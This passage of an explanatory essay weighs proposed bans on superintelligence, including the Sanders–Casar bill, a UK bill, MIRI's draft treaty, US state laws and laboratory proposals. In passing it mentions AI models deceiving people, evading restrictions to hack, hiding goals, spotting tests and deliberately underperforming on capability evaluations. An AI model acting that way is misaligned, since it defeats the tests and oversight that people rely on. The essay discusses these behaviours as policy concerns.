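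The scientists also considered what people would lose by giving up mirror organisms. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror organism. People would lose little by giving up the organism, and the scientists wanted research on the molecules to continue. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers discussed the harder problem of which earlier steps to restrict. One candidate was a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. It would help people make drugs but also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Lawmakers face the same problem in deciding how far short of superintelligence to stop AI research.

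The two cases fit the economic rule fairly well. Biologists chose care where they thought it would leave an acceptable risk, and prohibition where they thought care would not be enough and the benefit was small. Their choice was easier than the one AI developers face, because nobody stood to make large profits from mirror bacteria. Superintelligence might bring far greater benefits, which should be counted. But in the worked example, the benefit would have to grow more than twentyfold, from 100 to over 2,030, to justify running a system that could cause the larger accident.

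## The proposed prohibitions and what each assumes

In September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. The ban reflects the systems view, that superintelligence is too dangerous to allow at all, while the pause reflects the precautions view, that good rules could make other advanced AI safe enough.

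### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the bill's two definitions of superintelligence. One covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the other covers one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. "Most" is a lower bar than the "essentially all" in the Statement on Superintelligence. A court would also have to decide which people to compare a system with, since beating the average adult is much easier than beating the best expert.

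The definition based on the ability to destroy or disempower humanity would make any system with that ability illegal, even one that was perfectly aligned and would never hurt anyone. A permanent ban on such systems makes sense only if nobody can ever make one safe, or if a safe one would also be objectionable.

The sponsors' own reasons are narrower. In a press release from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders says he wants to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar says he wants to ban those "too powerful to control". If researchers learned to control a superintelligence, the ban would still apply even though these reasons no longer did. Sanders also refuses to leave humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Better alignment wouldn't address that complaint, though public ownership might. Robert Sparrow argues that even a kind superintelligence would dominate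 people who could not remove it, which is a better argument for a permanent ban than any in the press release.

Some of the bill's supporters may want less than a permanent ban. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company. Scholz thinks the most likely result of present development is an existential catastrophe. He called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future", and a conditional prohibition would be enough to achieve that.

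The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. GPT-4 took about twice that many in 2023, by Anthony Aguirre's figures, so the pause would affect every leading developer. It would begin at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

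The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. They include the capacity to:

- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

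In the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen explains that one of the six is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use.

This part of the bill fits awkwardly with the pause. A company could wait for the department to write its rules, apply for a charter and still be unable to run its best model until it removed a forbidden trait. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, suggests that they intend this, since it has the agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Safety engineers would call such removal inherently safer design. It is an open question whether developers can remove these traits and still have a useful system, since the skill that lets a model find vulnerabilities in other people's software also lets it fix them.

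Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years in some cases. Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway, so an engineer who trained a new model despite suspecting that it would speed up AI research might be guilty.

The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress and will lapse if it hasn't passed when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Casar is already planning a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He said in November that it would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans. The current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

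Other members of Congress have proposed weaker measures. Republican senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Two members of the House introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, that act would produce voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

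### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a member of the UK Parliament, has a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Backbench bills rarely become law against the government's wishes, so Sobel's bill has little chance of passing for now.

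Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called on 14 September for a general AI law and a single regulator to enforce it. In UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Sobel says that AI could bring great benefits and that regulation should be proportionate. Like Sanders and Casar, Sobel wants to ban superintelligence and regulate other AI.

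The government has not settled on an alternative. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office published Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

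Burnham's principle may imply more than he intends, because a country that insisted on human control would have to forbid superintelligence if people could never control it. Burnham and Sobel might therefore disagree about whether superintelligence is controllable, or only about whether one country should legislate alone.

### A treaty with a lower limit

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would last until people could develop superintelligence safely. It therefore assumes that AI systems built with present methods are themselves dangerous, but not that every future method would produce dangerous systems.

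The treaty would prohibit developers from training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would monitor training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the American pause begins, and about a twentieth of the amount used to train GPT-4. Training AlphaFold took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations by Aguirre's figures, a fiftieth of the level at which monitoring would start.

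MIRI sets the computation limit low because it would have to hold for a long time while training methods improved. The treaty would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, since better methods would make any such limit less effective. Scher and colleagues propose introducing the agreement in stages and describe ways to find and monitor existing AI chips.

The treaty depends on the United States and China, and neither has adopted it. Donald Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI shortly before China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September.

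### Measures that require precautions

Three American states already have laws that reflect the precautions view. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will apply to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, which no other state had required when Illinois passed the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

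A developer could meet all of these duties and still release a model that poses too much risk. A framework describes how a company plans to handle a danger, and an auditor can check whether the company followed that plan, but neither shows the public whether the plan is good enough. A $1 million fine is also small for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, since it equals about 18 hours of that revenue.

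California may go further with SB 27, a bill that state senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December. As *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the bill would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. They could use only a fixed share of their computing power for that research. They would also have to wait for a set period before using a new model to automate the research, though they could sell the model or use it for safety work during that period. Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's co-sponsors and hope the bill will slow AI development. Unlike the three existing laws, SB 27 would limit what accident law calls the activity level as well as the care level.

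OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits of another kind. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that their suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words to which the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

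perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

If a model gave the words of a two-word text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product would be 1/16 and the perplexity 4. This is about the same uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely words, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity is easy to measure and doesn't depend on whether a model shows its full abilities when tested. But a model rewarded for finishing long tasks can learn to carry them out without getting better at predicting text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made this sort of objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push laboratories towards training by reward. Such training contributed to the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July, so a limit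 that encouraged more of it could backfire.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had unilaterally delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, much as SB 27 would require. Smaller-scale research continues during the training delay, which forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay may still be worthwhile if the company finds a flaw that would have spoiled the model.

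| Measure | What it would do | Where it places the risk | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the Sanders and Casar bill | Forbid superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | The system | Only a new law |
| Pause in the same bill | Stop work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | Missing precautions | A staffed department with clear rules |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Forbid training above 10²⁴ operations | The system, under present methods | A way to develop superintelligence safely |
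| California, New York and Illinois laws | Require published safety plans and incident reports | Missing precautions | They contain no ban to lift |
| OpenAI's proposal | Limit how far AI may exceed people | The system, until safeguards catch up | Adequate safeguards at each limit |
| Anthropic's delay | Postpone one training run | Missing precautions | Six weeks or more of safety work |

Sobel's bill would forbid superintelligence as well, and places the risk in the system.

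### Definitions that catch systems already in use

Schlangen mainly objects that the American bill would outlaw AI that people already use. When the sponsors introduced it, they said that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on their list of forbidden traits. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research.

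The wording also applies outside laboratories. A university that kept a copy of an open-weight model able to hack would possess a forbidden system, and an investor in the company that made the model might have funded one. If the ability to deceive is enough to make a system forbidden, the ban might also cover a chatbot that can play the murderer in a mystery game.

The sponsors deny that today's systems are acceptably safe, so they could reply that it is no mistake for the bill to cover them. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes that the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs. Both are possible under the bill, since most AI programs can neither hack nor do research. But people who support the bill because they fear a future superintelligence may not realise that it could take away AI assistants they already use.

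Lawmakers could fix much of this by stating how strong a trait has to be before it is prohibited, for instance by forbidding a model that breaks into well-defended systems in more than a certain share of tests. Developers would then have a reason to stay just below the limit. When Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1994, partly by listing features such as bayonet mounts, manufacturers removed the features and sold very similar guns. A limit on hacking ability is a better rule, because a model that really can't hack is less dangerous, whereas removing a bayonet mount leaves a rifle about as deadly as before. But the rule depends on accurate tests, and a model may deliberately underperform on them.

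Bad definitions cause problems in both permanent and conditional bans, but the harm lasts longer in a permanent one. If a conditional ban covered a harmless system by mistake, its maker could get it released by showing that it was safe. Under a permanent ban, that evidence would not help unless the legislature changed the law.

### The benefits people would lose

Daniel Castro (2026), president of the Washington think tank ITIF, called the Sanders and Casar proposal "a profound mistake". He expects more capable AI to speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. His objection is strongest against the pause, which would immediately stop work on commercial products. It is less clear how much families would lose without superintelligence, because narrower systems might provide many of the same benefits.

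The harm a ban does depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose superintelligence would save a million more lives a year than narrower tools could. A ten-year ban would then result in ten million more deaths, or 0.125% of a world population of eight billion. If the ban lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points, it would save more lives than it lost, even counting only people alive today. A century-long ban would result in 100 million more deaths, so it would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 points.

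These numbers are invented, but the objection is clearly stronger against a permanent ban, because the losses would keep growing even if someone found a way to remove the danger. Against a conditional ban, the objection is mainly a reason to do the safety research quickly.

### Rivals who do not stop

Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The worry is that if the United States stopped, another country might carry on and build the first superintelligence. Trump expresses this worry as "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

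The strength of this objection depends on where the danger lies. Suppose that the first superintelligence decides everyone's future, and that good precautions make a large difference. A careful country would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one a 20% chance. If the careful country has a 70% chance of getting there first, the total risk is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%.

If the careful country drops out, the risk rises to 20%. On these numbers a ban in one country would roughly double the danger.

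Now suppose that precautions hardly matter and that any superintelligence built by present methods has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is the same whichever country builds it first, so the careful country gains nothing by racing. It might gain something by stopping, because a remaining developer with less competition might take longer. Someone who takes the systems view of superintelligence can therefore support a ban in one country without being naive about the others.

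The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for Trump and Xi to reach a deal that each side could verify. Rivals are a serious problem for any ban that covers only one country, whether or not the ban includes a condition for lifting it. A treaty would largely avoid this problem if the main rivals joined and obeyed it.

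### Enforcing a ban

Inspectors could find large training runs fairly easily, because such runs need a lot of chips. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would need about 79 years to reach the treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations, but a thousand would need only 29 days. The largest developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so a secret project could break the limit with a small fraction of that number, and inspectors who looked only for enormous data centres would miss it.

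Enforcement gets harder as methods improve. At the rate of improvement that Aguirre cites, ten chips could do after five years what had taken a thousand, and inspectors would have to search for hardware that could fit in a cupboard. This is the best argument for restricting research as well as training, although inspectors would find ideas harder to track than chips.

Some proposals would restrict data centres instead. According to U.S. Congress (2026), Sanders introduced a separate bill in March that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon both oppose data centres. Inspectors could easily spot a data centre under construction. But the bill would also block data centres meant for harmless uses, and existing ones are already big enough to train a dangerous system.

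All bans need enforcement, but a permanent ban needs it indefinitely, while the prohibited systems may keep getting cheaper to build. A conditional ban might end before enforcement became unworkable, but if it didn't, it would have the same weakness.

Criminal penalties could also discourage testing. Recklessness depends on what a person knew, so an engineer might prefer not to find out what a model could do. The bill partly addresses this by requiring developers to submit their plans and get approval for release, so that testing would not be left to them alone.

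### Safety research that needs advanced models

Researchers study AI deception by examining systems that deceive people. The ban on precursor traits would make it illegal for a laboratory to keep such a system for study. Dean Ball raised a version of this objection to the Statement on Superintelligence.

Researchers could still learn a lot from less advanced models. Lawmakers could also license certain laboratories to keep dangerous systems in secure buildings, as governments do for dangerous viruses. SB 27 would similarly let developers use a new model for safety and security during the waiting period. But safety research can also make a system more capable. For example, a method that stops an agent from abandoning its instructions partway through a task makes the agent safer, but also a better product.

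This objection applies almost entirely to conditional bans. A conditional ban is supposed to end once somebody has done the necessary research, so it defeats its own purpose if it makes that research impossible. A permanent ban doesn't depend on future research in this way, though its supporters would lose some knowledge that could help them detect illegal systems.

### What evidence could lift a conditional ban

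Nobody could test a superintelligence while a ban was in force, so the evidence for lifting it would have to come from weaker systems. The most useful evidence would be successful predictions. If scientists correctly predicted how several successive generations of models would behave under pressure, people would have some reason to trust their predictions about the next one. Explaining each model's behaviour afterwards would be much less convincing.

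Scientists could also test whether they can find hidden goals. One team would secretly train a model to pursue some goal, and another would examine the model and try to discover it. If the examiners succeeded in 59 trials out of 59, they could be 95% confident that they missed fewer than one in 20, because

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

They would need about 3,000 consecutive successes to show with the same confidence that they missed fewer than one in 1,000. Even then, a planted goal might be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training. The results would also need to hold for models that identified the situation as a possible test.

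OpenAI's proposal handles the lack of direct evidence better than a single yes-or-no condition does. Developers would go slightly beyond the last approved limit, gather evidence and use it to argue for the next limit. That works as long as a failure at each level is small enough to survive. At some level a failure might not be survivable, and evidence from the level below would then have to be enough to justify going ahead. Nobody knows where that level is, which is a reason to keep the steps small and raise the standard of evidence with each one.

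Agreement among scientists is not the same as a low risk. Suppose that 90 experts out of 100 put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, and that the other ten put it at 20%. Most people would call that a broad consensus. But the average estimate is

(90 × 0.1% + 10 × 20%) ÷ 100 = 2.09%,

which is about twenty times what the majority believes. A judge who gave every expert equal weight would reject a system that the vote would approve. It would be better to ask why the ten disagree. If they know about a type of failure that the others have not considered, their estimate deserves more weight than their numbers suggest.

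### Who would decide

Somebody would have to choose the experts. Scientists at AI companies would profit from approval, but they know the systems best, and a panel without them would lack much of the relevant knowledge. People who had already signed petitions for or against a ban would be equally hard to trust. Governments could appoint a panel with members from several countries, publish its reasoning and let the companies give evidence without a vote. Yoshua Bengio already leads an international report that reviews AI safety research for governments, though it does not rule on which systems developers may build.

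OpenAI's proposal leaves much of the judgment to laboratories, at least until governments take over. Rival laboratories might check one another strictly, since each would like to slow the others down. They might also agree to call one another's safeguards adequate because that suits them all.

The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would avoid most of these difficulties because its end would depend on whether a department has staff and rules, rather than on safety. Officials can check that without settling any scientific question. But the condition could be met while the risk was still too high, for example if a president who disliked regulation staffed the department quickly and approved weak rules. The pause could also last for years if Congress refused to fund the department, even if every laboratory had excellent safeguards.

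The Statement on Superintelligence also demands public buy-in, which raises a separate problem. A country could hold a parliamentary vote or a referendum, but a superintelligence built there would affect everyone, and no existing vote includes the whole world. A treaty could require approval by each member's government, which would give every member a veto.

### When nobody can meet the condition

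A conditional ban, while in force, blocks development of the same systems as a permanent one. If its condition is impossible to meet, as strict proof of safety may be, the ban will never be lifted.

Unlike a permanent ban, a ban with a condition that nobody can meet yet specifies what researchers would have to show and gives companies a reason to pay for the work. Suppose there is a 30% chance of finding a safe method within 50 years. A conditional ban would let people use that method when it arrived. Under a permanent ban, they would first have to persuade a legislature to change the law, and fewer people might have looked for the method because nobody could legally use it.

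Companies that hope for approval might keep their chips and research teams ready for the end of the ban and spend money lobbying for an easier standard. A permanent ban would reduce that incentive by making superintelligence a bad investment. Even someone who thinks safe superintelligence is possible therefore has a practical reason to prefer a permanent ban, provided the benefits of superintelligence are small.

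A legislature also cannot make a ban permanent. Congress can repeal any ordinary law by passing another, and it would not need evidence of safety to do so. A later majority that feared China or needed money could repeal the ban in the Sanders and Casar bill. It could just as easily repeal a conditional ban before anyone had met the condition. A treaty is somewhat harder to abandon, because a country that left would alarm the others and might set off the race that the treaty was meant to prevent.
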